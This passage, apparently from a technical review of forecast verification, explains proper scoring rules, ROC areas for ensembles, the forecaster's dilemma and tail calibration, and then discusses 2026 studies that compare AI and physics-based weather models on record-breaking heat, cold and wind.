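Using an improper score would be worse. Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with a gambling score, in which forecasters bet on whether each cell of a map will have an earthquake and share the stakes. Serafini and colleagues show that ranking forecasters by their winnings against a common reference model is improper. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.004. A forecaster who states the true probability can expect to win 0.0009 per unit staked, while one who states 0 can expect to win 0.0010. The forecaster who states 0 wins more on average because the reference probability is too high and stating 0 puts the whole stake on no earthquake. Under the Brier score, no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, however poor the reference model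 is.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score. Siegert and colleagues, who call it the Ignorance score, explain that if one forecast scores lower than another by Δ, it gave the outcome e^Δ times as much probability. A difference of 0.69 therefore means about twice as much probability.

The logarithmic score responds to relative errors. Forecasting 0.02 for an event with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, and so does forecasting 0.51 for an event with a probability of 0.50. The first error adds 0.0031 to the expected logarithmic score and the second only 0.0002. Forecasting twice the true probability of a rare event matters more to most users than a slight error in a probability near one half, so the logarithmic score is appealing for rare events. Jewson and colleagues had already proposed a closely related measure, the likelihood,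 in 2003. It is the product of the probabilities given to all the observed outcomes, and it is highest when the total logarithmic score is lowest. Smith and Ziehmann discussed both measures for rare events, alongside the Brier score and the ROC area, in *On contrasting measures of skill for probability forecasts* (2004).

Siegert and colleagues quote Benedetti's 2010 argument that only the logarithmic score meets three basic requirements. One requirement is that a score should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For a yes/no event, every score meets this requirement, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no". The argument is therefore weaker for event forecasts than for forecasts with many possible categories.

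Raw ensembles often give a probability of exactly 0, and a single event after such a forecast makes the average score infinite. Two ensembles with infinite scores cannot be ranked, even if one missed a single event and the other missed hundreds.

Researchers therefore change the zeros before scoring. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) replaces forecasts of 0 with 0.01 and forecasts of 1 with 0.99 when it fits a recalibration curve. The choice of replacement values has a large effect on the score. The table shows the results of several versions for the four-member ensemble, for which 14 events followed a forecast of 0 and six non-events followed a forecast of 1.

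| Forecasts scored | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| k/M, unchanged | infinite |
| k/M, with 0.0001 and 0.9999 at the ends | 0.346 |
| k/M, with 0.001 and 0.999 at the ends | 0.300 |
| k/M, with 0.01 and 0.99 at the ends | 0.260 |
| (k + 2s)/(M + 2), where s is the base rate | 0.232 |
| Always the base rate, 0.10 | 0.325 |

The same ensemble scores clearly better than the base rate when forecast probabilities of zero are replaced by 0.01, and worse when they are replaced by 0.0001. For an event with a base rate of 0.001, a replacement of 0.01 would be ten times that rate and badly overstate the risk on most days. The logarithmic score thus evaluates the ensemble together with the rule for handling zeros. It works best when the forecasting service issues probabilities that are never exactly 0 or 1, because the score then evaluates the probabilities users received.

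Serafini and colleagues think the choice of score should depend on the task. They suggest that the logarithmic score may suit an alarm system where overconfidence could put lives at risk, and the Brier score may suit uses where overconfidence is less dangerous.

### What a forecast of zero contains

An ensemble forecast of 0 rarely means that the event is impossible. If each of 50 members independently has a 1% chance of producing the event, the chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. That chance is 95% if the true probability is 0.1%, and 8% if it is 5%. Zero forecasts therefore include cases with very different risks.

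An invented record of 10,000 days shows how much this can hide. The event has a base rate of 1%, and the 50-member ensemble is perfect, meaning that the chance of each member predicting the event equals the event's true probability.

| True probability | Days | Expected events | Days with no member above the threshold | Expected events on those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 7,610 | 7.6 |
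| 2% | 1,600 | 32 | 580 | 11.7 |
| 15% | 400 | 60 | 0 | 0.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 8,190 | 19.3 |

About 19 of the 100 events follow a forecast of 0. Most of these 19 occur on the 580 days with a true probability of 2%, which make up only 7% of the zero forecasts. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 should protect on those days, but can't tell them from the 7,610 days with a much lower risk because k/M is 0 on all of them.

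A reliability diagram hides this too. It would show all 8,190 days as a single point, with a forecast probability of 0 and an observed frequency of 0.24%, which looks almost perfect. Ten equal-width bins would be worse, because the first would contain every forecast below 10%, which is where nearly all the information about a rare event lies.

At higher probabilities the problem is too few cases. Suppose one member out of 50 is above the threshold on 200 occasions, and the forecast of 2% is correct each time. The expected number of events is four, but the middle 95% of outcomes runs from one to eight, so the observed frequency could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4% by chance. A forecaster who saw 4% might conclude that the ensemble underestimates the risk by half, and correcting for this would make good forecasts worse. Wider probability bins contain more events, but they also group together cases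 with a wider range of risks.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Even a proper score can rank the wrong forecast first when the record is short. Serafini and colleagues compare two earthquake forecasts over 10,000 map cells, one with a probability of 0.001 in every cell and the other with a third of that. They compute a confidence interval for the expected difference in score and prefer one forecast only if the interval excludes zero. With the Brier score, they prefer the first forecast only if at least 13 cells have an earthquake, and the second only if at most one does.

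If the first forecast is right, the expected number is 10, and the chance of seeing 13 or more is only 21%. So a forecast three times too low would usually go undetected in a record of 10,000 cases. Serafini and colleagues consider "no preference" a useful result, since it shows that the forecasts perform similarly or that the comparison needs more data.

In *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008) derived an exact expression for the sampling variance of the Brier score for weather forecasts with varying probabilities. It needs only simple averages of the forecasts and observations, so a centre can compute it together with the score. The METplus verification software includes it (METplus, *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*). The sample value of the Brier skill score is biased when climatology is the reference, and they had to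 approximate both its bias and its variance. In their experiments with artificial forecasts of infrequent events, it took a few hundred pairs of forecasts and observations to establish that a forecast had any skill.

The four-member ensemble's Brier score of 0.0745, for example, has a standard error of 0.0058 if the cases are independent. If we treat the base rate as known, its skill score of 0.17 has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.32, even with 1,000 cases and 100 events. With 300 cases and the same frequencies, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.44, and we couldn't tell whether the ensemble was better than forecasting the base rate. For an event with a base rate of 1%, it would take 10,000 cases to get 100 events.

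Model output is also seldom independent in time, and two models predicting the same atmosphere may have correlated forecasts (Gilleland, Hering and colleagues, 2018, *Testing the tests*). Standard tests account for neither kind of correlation. Correlation in time makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow, so a researcher who ignores it will too often conclude that a forecast has skill.

Rare events make this worse because they tend to occur together. Suppose a service warned before half of 60 heavy rain events. If the events were independent, its hit rate of 0.50 would have a standard error of 0.065. But if they came from six storms that each affected ten stations, and the service caught or missed each storm as a whole, the standard error would be 0.20, because the record would contain only six independent cases.

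Block resampling, which Loveday and colleagues used for thunderstorm forecasts, keeps each storm in one piece as far as possible. The researcher divides the record into blocks of consecutive days, each containing all the stations, and draws blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until the new record is as long as the original. The spread of the scores over many such records measures the uncertainty.

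*The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's single physical forecast, using 1,000 resamples with five-day blocks. For European temperatures six days ahead in the summer of 2022, Pangu-Weather had the larger area under the ROC curve. The difference was statistically significant for thresholds between the 75th and 90th percentiles, but not for higher ones. A summer contains only about 18 five-day blocks, and one or two heatwaves can account for most of its extreme days. Longer blocks would contain whole heatwaves but leave even fewer blocks to draw from.

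### The missing part of the ROC curve

The all-zero category also distorts the ROC curve. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson (2021), in *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events*, examined this by comparing ECMWF's 50-member forecasts of daily rain with measurements at weather stations around the world from September 2019 to August 2020. Their main event was more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours, which had a base rate of about 1%.

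The most cautious rule, apart from always warning, is to warn when at least one member of the ensemble forecasts more than 50 mm. For a rare event, even this rule has a low false alarm rate, so all the points on the ROC diagram cluster near the left side. A long straight line joins the last point to the top right corner. It represents the cases in which no member exceeds the threshold, which all have the same forecast probability of zero.

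As a rule of thumb, half of the ROC curve has no points when an ensemble has M members and the base rate is 1/M, provided that the forecasts are close to calibrated. The slope of the curve at a given forecast probability equals the odds of the event at that probability divided by the odds at the base rate. The lowest forecast above 0 is 1/M, so if the base rate is also 1/M, the slope at the last point is 1, as it is at the middle of a symmetric ROC curve. For 50 members this happens at a base rate of 2%. At a base rate of 1%, the slope at the last point is about 2, so the points stop before the middle.

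As with the four-member ensemble, the straight-line area is therefore smaller than the binormal one. The two areas can also rank forecasts differently. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson predicted rain above 50 mm using either the share of members above 20 mm or the share above 50 mm. The 20 mm share had a higher straight-line AUC but a slightly lower binormal AUC. It was zero less often, although the 50 mm share was potentially more informative.

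They then ran experiments to find out what makes the two areas change. The table gives the improvement in each.

| Change to the forecasts | Straight-line AUC | Binormal AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One day ahead instead of five | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Random noise added to each of 50 members | 4.5% | none |
| Two noisy copies of each member, 100 in all | 7.9% | none |
| 50 original members instead of 10, each set expanded to 50 values with noise | 7.4% | 1.5% |

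The first row shows a real gain in skill, because a forecast for tomorrow contains more information than one for five days ahead. The noise in the second row represents the difference between average rain over a grid square and rain at one gauge. Its distribution depended only on the amount of rain in the member, with the same settings for every forecast, so it added no information about which days were dangerous. But it pushed more members above 50 mm, which left fewer forecasts with a probability of zero, and it raised the straight-line AUC nearly as much as shortening the lead time by four days did.

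Drawing the noise twice for each member raised the gain to 7.9%, again without any new weather information. A developer who looked only at this number would think the change was a bigger improvement than shortening the lead time from five days to one. The binormal AUC stayed the same to two decimal places, because the new points lay on the same underlying curve as the old ones.

The noise still increased the economic value of the forecasts for users with cost-loss ratios of 2% or less, who need to distinguish between very small risks. The straight-line AUC correctly reflected this gain in the forecasts as issued, but it would be wrong to conclude that the weather model had improved.

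In the last row, both ensembles could issue the same set of probabilities, so the difference came from the number of original members. In theory, the expected CRPS of a calibrated ensemble with M members is proportional to 1 + 1/M, so going from 10 to 50 members reduces it by 1 − 1.02/1.10, or 7.3%. The extra members thus add real information, but the binormal AUC rises by much less because it already extrapolates beyond the available thresholds.

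The same effect may explain part of a result from southern France. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts*, tested a 17-member ensemble on three-hour rainfall. Rainfall exceeded 20 mm in about 0.1% of cases. For this event, the raw ensemble's ROC curve looked like that of random guessing, while the post-processed forecasts still discriminated well. With only 17 members and such a rare event, most of the raw curve must be missing. Post-processing filled in the curve by producing a full distribution, but it also used other predictors, such as humidity and atmospheric instability, so some of its advantage was probably real. The raw ensemble was also biased and had too little spread.

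### Ranking the zero forecasts

Ben Bouallègue and Richardson's remedy is to look again at the cases in which no member exceeds the event threshold. If the members average 9 mm of rain, a total above 50 mm is more likely than if they average 0.3 mm. They therefore ranked the zero forecasts by the ensemble mean, using 13 thresholds from 0.1 to 15 mm. If the mean exceeds j of the 13, the new forecast is

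j/(50 × 14)

A mean of 0.3 mm exceeds two of the thresholds and gives 0.003, while a mean of 9 mm exceeds 11 of them and gives 0.016. Every new value is below 1/50 = 0.02, so a case with one member above 50 mm still ranks higher than any case with none. These values are useful only for ranking the cases, and a service would have to calibrate them before issuing them as probabilities.

In the invented record of 10,000 days, separating the 580 riskier days from the other zeros would raise the straight-line AUC by 0.04. In the real forecasts, ranking by the mean filled in the missing part of the curve. The straight-line and binormal areas became almost identical, and both were close to the binormal area of the original forecasts. The extrapolated skill could therefore be achieved without new model runs or statistical training. As with the added noise, users with cost-loss ratios below 2% gained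 the extra value.

Using the same 50 mm threshold worldwide leaves some doubt about the size of the gain, because the ensemble mean is also higher in wetter places. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson therefore repeated the test with each location's 99th percentile as the threshold.

In the same test, the ensemble mean alone had a higher straight-line AUC than the raw probabilities, but it was no better anywhere on the performance diagram, and no user would have gained by switching to it. Its AUC was higher because the mean takes many different values and so produces few ties. The mean is useful for ranking forecasts with zero raw probability, but it discards the information in the members that do exceed the threshold. Ben Bouallègue (2023), in *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events*, later compared a new index with the ensemble mean anomaly and two other summaries of the ensemble,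 including the Extreme Forecast Index.

Ben Bouallègue and Richardson also calculated the areas for three rainfall thresholds in four regions and four seasons. The straight-line AUC dropped once the base rate fell below about 3%, while the other two estimates rose slightly as events became rarer. A centre that used only the straight-line AUC might conclude that its ensemble is worse at forecasting extreme rain than moderate rain, when the drop is due to having too few members. Below a base rate of about 1%, both the straight-line and binormal areas of the raw forecasts were too uncertain to draw useful conclusions from. The binormal area was the more uncertain of the two, because a line fitted through tightly clustered points can tilt easily. Ranking the zeros gave more stable results.

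They advise reporting both the binormal and the straight-line AUC and describing exactly how the probabilities were formed. Researchers should use every possible number of members as a threshold, not a few fixed probability bins. To compare the underlying discrimination of two systems, they should form the probabilities in the same way, with the same number of possible values, and check that one system does not simply produce more rain than the other. The binormal AUC is better for comparing potential skill, and the straight-line AUC is better for measuring what a particular set of probabilities achieves. If the straight-line AUC is clearly smaller, a centre may be able to improve its forecasts of rare events by making better use of the members it already has.

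## How the choice of measure changed the verdict on record-breaking weather

### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2026 several research groups tested whether AI weather models can forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They used much of the same data but reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured different things. One cause was judging forecasts only on the occasions when an extreme event happened.

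The running example shows what is wrong with this practice. In the 100 cases with the event, the four-member ensemble's squared errors add up to 35.75, an average of 0.36. A forecaster who always gives the event a probability of 1 gets a perfect average of 0 on the same cases. Over all 1,000 cases, however, that forecaster's Brier score is 0.90, which is worse than the ensemble's 0.0745.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its name. The public mostly examines forecasts after a disaster, and a forecaster who expects this does best by always predicting one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that such a forecaster can exaggerate without penalty, because nobody checks the forecast if the extreme event doesn't happen. The stakes can be high, as when an Italian court in 2012 convicted six scientists and an official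 of involuntary manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated quantity that has a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. The best possible forecast is the predictable part. A deliberately bad "extremist" forecast always adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the best forecast and only 1.61 for the extremist.

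The best forecast does badly on those cases because large outcomes are partly luck. When the outcome is 2, the best forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. When the outcome is 3, the best forecast averages 1, which is 2 too low. A perfect forecast of the average therefore underestimates extremes, and the error grows with the size of the extreme. The effect is weaker when most of the variation is predictable.

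Scoring complete distributions doesn't remove the problem. If only outcomes above a threshold are scored, forecasters get their best expected score by cutting off the part of their distribution below the threshold and scaling up the rest. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of a record would then get the best expected score by issuing a forecast in which a record is certain.

### Scoring the tail over all cases

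The usual remedy is to keep every case but score only the part of the forecast that concerns extreme values. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by integrating the Brier score over event thresholds from a chosen value t upwards:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the observation y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Replacing every forecast and observed value below t with t and then computing the ordinary CRPS gives the same number.

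Take the earlier rainfall forecast of 12, 31, 58 and 95 mm, with t = 50 mm. If 40 mm falls, the score is

8 × 0.25 + 37 × 0.0625 = 4.3 mm

which is the part of the full CRPS of 10.25 mm that comes from thresholds above 50 mm. If no rain falls, the score is also 4.3 mm. The forecaster pays this penalty for giving heavy rain a substantial probability on a day without it. If 70 mm falls, the score is 10.3 mm, mostly because three of the four members were below that amount.

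The threshold-weighted CRPS is proper as long as the researcher chooses t without looking at the outcomes. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist had a better ordinary CRPS than the best forecast on the largest 5% of outcomes, at 0.79 to 0.96 (lower is better). When the threshold-weighted CRPS was calculated over all cases, the best forecast scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. But a forecast that always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, almost the same as the best forecast.

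Concentrating on the tail also discards evidence. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct distribution with a heavier-tailed one, and tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score were much better at identifying the correct one than tests that used only the extreme tail. A weighted score suits a user who cares only about extremes, but it doesn't make up for having few extremes in the data.

### Tail calibration

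A forecast with a good tail score can still have unreliable probabilities. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution from every forecast with the wrong tail behaviour. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to whole classes of scores and proposed checking tail calibration directly. Its definition has two conditions, which should hold as the threshold t approaches the highest possible value.

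The occurrence condition is that values above t happen as often as forecast, so that the observed frequency divided by the average forecast probability approaches 1. The severity condition concerns how far values go beyond t once they exceed it. For a forecast F, the distribution above the threshold is

F_t(y) = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

and over all cases with an observation above t, the values F_t(y) should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

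Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance of more than 40°C and a 5% chance of more than 42°C. Then F_t(42) = (0.95 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.75, so the forecast implies that if the temperature passes 40°C, there is a one-in-four chance that it also passes 42°C. Over many days when the temperature passes 40°C, a quarter of the temperatures should fall in the top quarter of their forecast distributions above 40°C.

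A forecast can meet one condition and fail the other. If a forecaster doubles every probability in the tail, the ratios between them stay the same, so severity remains correct but the forecaster predicts twice as many extremes as occur. Allen and colleagues also describe a "misinformed" forecaster who has the right mix of calm and volatile forecasts but issues them on the wrong days. This forecaster predicts the right number of extremes on average, but most extremes come on volatile days. If the forecast for such a day was calm, the extremes are far more severe than it implied.

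Checking the whole distribution doesn't replace checking these conditions. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that a forecast can be calibrated overall but not in the tail, or the reverse.

### The first verdict

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) was the first global comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts of records. It took its records from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and defined them as values beyond any from 1979 to 2017. It compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast.

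HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on the observed records. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew as the record-breaking margin increased. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that "for the most extreme and potentially high-impact events, physics-based models remain indispensable". *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) brought the result to a wider audience.

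The AI models in the study were deterministic, so they gave one value instead of an ensemble. Physics World reported that the team was already testing probabilistic ones. Developers usually train deterministic models to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C and the record is 40°C. The best forecast under squared error is 39°C, so a model that minimises it would never predict a record here. A single run of a physical model gives one of the possible outcomes, so it would predict a record half the time.

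This explains why deterministic AI models predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. On the days that reach 42°C, the forecast of 39°C has a squared error of 9. A physical run that gives 36°C or 42°C at random has an average squared error of 18 on those days. HRES must therefore have had another advantage on the observed records, such as more detail, a tendency to forecast high values or observations that suited it.

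### Misses against false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applied several measures to the same set of forecasts, comparing HRES with versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora adapted for daily use. Zhongwei Zhang also led the April study. The forecasts were for land areas in 2022, up to ten days ahead. The table gives the paper's results for heat records, with all lead times combined. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

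| Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Misses per 100 records | False alarms per 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 82 | 18 |

HRES detected more records than any of the AI models, but it predicted 1.5 times as many as occurred. Compared with Aurora, it had 26 fewer misses and 88 more false alarms per 100 records. HRES is therefore better for users who consider a miss more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. These users have a cost-loss ratio below about 0.23, a range that includes the published estimates for orchards and winter roads. Users with higher ratios would do better with Aurora.

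Biegert and colleagues used three tail measures that treat these errors very differently. The first is the mean squared error on observed records only, as in the April study. It does not count false alarms on days without a record. HRES generally came first on this measure for heat, cold and wind.

The second measure is a threshold-weighted squared error over all cases. HRES did considerably worse than every AI model on this measure at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best. This measure isn't neutral either, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the observation are equally far from the record on opposite sides. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's score for heat records, while misses made up 58% of Aurora's.

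The third measure first recalibrates each model's forecasts into probability distributions and then computes the threshold-weighted CRPS. On this measure, HRES no longer had a consistent advantage, and Aurora had the best score for heat records ten days ahead. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had earlier used the same method and found that AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings. Both results describe potential skill, because the method recalibrates the forecasts on the same cases it uses to evaluate them.

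Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted squared error into discrimination and miscalibration. The models discriminated about equally well, although Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest, and most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. The forecasts therefore contained much the same information about records, and their ranking depended mainly on how each measure penalised over- and underprediction.

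### Turning the ensembles into record probabilities

An ensemble avoids the choice between an average and a single possible outcome, because the share of members above the old record gives a probability of breaking it. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on record temperatures over land in 2022. They checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, which HRES uses as its starting point.

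They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell, calendar month and hour of the day. Unlike the April study, they scored every case, with or without a record. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's fair Brier score for records was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, with a 90% interval from 23% to 26%. GenCast's was 21% better, and correcting the ECMWF ensemble with EMOS improved its score by 14%. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which also accounts for the intensity of the heat, showed similar gains.

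WeatherNext 2 also closely met both conditions of tail calibration. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as it predicted, and its probabilities for how far temperatures would exceed the old record were reliable. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as ECMWF's raw ensemble predicted.

London broke its temperature record on the afternoon of 19 July 2022, and the temperature was above every member of the ECMWF forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours earlier. Both AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. Over the whole year, 39–45% of records were above every ECMWF member, depending on lead time, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

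This last measure is subject to the forecaster's dilemma because it uses only observed records. ECMWF's ensemble after EMOS did as well as WeatherNext 2 on it, at 9–16%, but predicted about 40% too many records. Its Brier score, which includes the false alarms, was clearly worse than WeatherNext 2's.

Wessel and colleagues also examined HRES, which was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble on more than 80% of the observed records. They say HRES had small errors on records because a single run is not pulled towards the average. That can't be the whole reason, since a run no different from the ensemble's members would be above the mean only about half the time, whatever weather followed. HRES also had a finer grid than the ensemble, and its own analysis supplied the observations, so either could have helped.

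The advantage of the AI ensembles varied by region. For heat extremes in Asia, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 31–32% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble. In Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, its gain for records was 9–12%, and GenCast's was only 1–2%. These results cover a single year, so a few heatwaves could strongly affect a region's result.

### Heat, cold and wind beyond the old record

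*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to cold and wind, and to records broken by a wide margin. It tested four AI ensembles against ECMWF's over land in 2022: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. ERA5 supplied both the records, for 1979 to 2021, and the verifying observations in the main comparison. The table gives the improvement over ECMWF's ensemble in threshold-weighted CRPS, with the old record as the threshold.

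| Record | Two days ahead, range of the four AI ensembles | Ten days ahead, range of the four AI ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |

For wind two days ahead, three of the ensembles were 16–19% better than ECMWF's, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps scaled to the local standard deviation of the month's highest values over the years. Ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the old wind record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were both about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 21% worse.

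For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew as the margin above the record increased, reaching 55–62% in two-day forecasts of heat two standard deviations above the record. But only 28 combinations of grid cell and time had such extreme heat, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble also predicted such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred in ERA5. The growing gap may therefore reflect ECMWF's false alarms more than the AI models' ability to predict extreme heat.

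Van Velthoven and colleagues split each score into cases with and without a record. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred. On the observed records alone, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Avoiding false alarms is a real improvement, but it doesn't give better warning of the heat that arrives. For deep cold records, however, WeatherNext 2 did much better on the observed events, with an average threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.38 K, compared with 0.74 K for ECMWF's ensemble.

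The paper also proves the general form of the simulation result above. Even an ideal forecast of the average underpredicts outcomes selected for being extreme, and for a given forecast situation, a stricter selection never reduces this underprediction. The growing errors in the April study are therefore not enough to show that AI models can't extrapolate.

### How the reference data changed the ranking

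Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell on Earth, so researchers verify global forecasts against an estimate of past weather, usually ERA5 or the operational analysis. ERA5 uses one older version of ECMWF's model throughout, with a grid of about 31 km. The 2022 operational analysis used a newer version with a grid of about 9 km. The two differ most over mountains and near coasts, where the finer grid captures more local detail.

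Small differences between ERA5 and the operational analysis matter greatly when the event is a record. Wessel and colleagues applied the same ERA5 thresholds to both and counted 622,799 record cases in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 cases were records in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid and a longer baseline, and found more heat records in ERA5 (5,129) than in the operational analysis (3,514). Which data set has more records therefore depends on the details of the comparison.

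Van Velthoven and colleagues isolated the effect in a new test of deterministic forecasts for 2020. They selected the records from ERA5, then measured the size of the errors against each reference, using the same forecasts and cases each time. The table gives the root mean squared errors for forecasts two days ahead.

| Records and reference for errors | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
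| Heat, ERA5 | 2.27 K | 1.42 K | 1.48 K | 1.42 K |
| Heat, operational analysis | 0.87 K | 1.40 K | 1.42 K | 1.49 K |
| Wind, ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s | 1.60 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| Wind, operational analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s | 1.53 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, changing the reference data moves HRES from clearly the worst model to clearly the best. The same reversal appears in the errors over all cases, so it isn't limited to extremes. Each model does best against the data it most resembles. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ERA5 in this test, and HRES starts from the operational analysis. HRES has the smallest wind error with either reference, so the April finding is more robust for wind than for heat, though it still concerns only observed records.

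AI ensembles show the same dependence. Google pretrained WeatherNext 2 on ERA5, then fine-tuned it on the operational analysis, which also supplies its starting conditions. Measured against that analysis, its CRPS for all temperatures two days ahead was 31% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, while the other three AI ensembles, trained on ERA5, were 43–61% worse than ECMWF's. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference instead, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score for records than the AI ensembles at 72 hours, but the AI ensembles were still better at 84 hours.

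For a more independent reference, Wessel and colleagues used observations from 5,778 weather stations and defined records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. The test isn't wholly independent, because both analyses draw on station data, but none of the models tested had been trained directly on these stations.

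They also tried correcting the scores for disagreement between the two analyses, treating it as random error in whether a record occurred. The corrected scores favoured the AI ensembles with either analysis taken as the truth. This is weaker evidence than the station results, because much of the disagreement is systematic, for example over mountains, and the correction pooled all grid cells. The corrected scores are also no longer proper.

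### Better temperatures, worse record probabilities

Post-processing adds another complication. In November, Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, applied EMOS to several forecasts, refitting it on recent cases through the year. They also tested their own method, STAC, a neural network that turns Pangu-Weather's single forecasts into a 50-member ensemble. Part of its training emphasises the upper tail. They verified the forecasts against ERA5 and defined the event as a daily maximum temperature above the 1979–2017 record for that place and month.

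The table gives their results for the first seven days of the forecasts. The last column is the forecast number of records divided by the observed number, so values above 1 mean overprediction.

| Forecast | CRPS (K) | Brier score for records × 10,000 | AUC for records | Forecast/observed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 0.964 | 25.0 | 0.986 | 0.37 |
| WeatherNext 2 with EMOS | 0.687 | 23.8 | 0.992 | 1.97 |
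| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 1.023 | 28.2 | 0.980 | 1.09 |
| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 0.815 | 30.0 | 0.989 | 2.81 |
| STAC | 0.746 | 21.2 | 0.983 | 1.07 |

EMOS improved WeatherNext 2's CRPS by 29%, but the number of records it forecast went from about a third of the observed number to almost twice the observed number. ECMWF's ensemble forecast about the right number of records before correction and nearly three times the right number afterwards. Its CRPS improved, but its Brier score for records got worse. Records occurred in about 0.3% of cases, so always giving them a probability of 0 would have scored about 31 on the table's scale, and ECMWF's forecast after EMOS was hardly better.

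A forecast can have a good CRPS despite such errors because the score depends mostly on common temperatures. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 29°C and a standard deviation of 1.2°C, and EMOS gives the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1.5°C. Its expected CRPS is only 1.4% worse than that of the true distribution. But if the record is 32°C, EMOS gives a 2.3% probability of breaking it, nearly four times the true probability of 0.6%. Wang and colleagues did not determine how much of the real overprediction came from the spread, the mean or the shape of the fitted distribution.

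The overprediction grew for more extreme events. WeatherNext 2 with EMOS predicted 1.3 times as many days above the 99th percentile as occurred, and 6.7 times as many days more than one standard deviation above the old record. STAC's ratio of predicted to observed days stayed close to 1 throughout, though only 654 cases exceeded the old record by that much, and its interval for them ran from 0.59 to 1.77.

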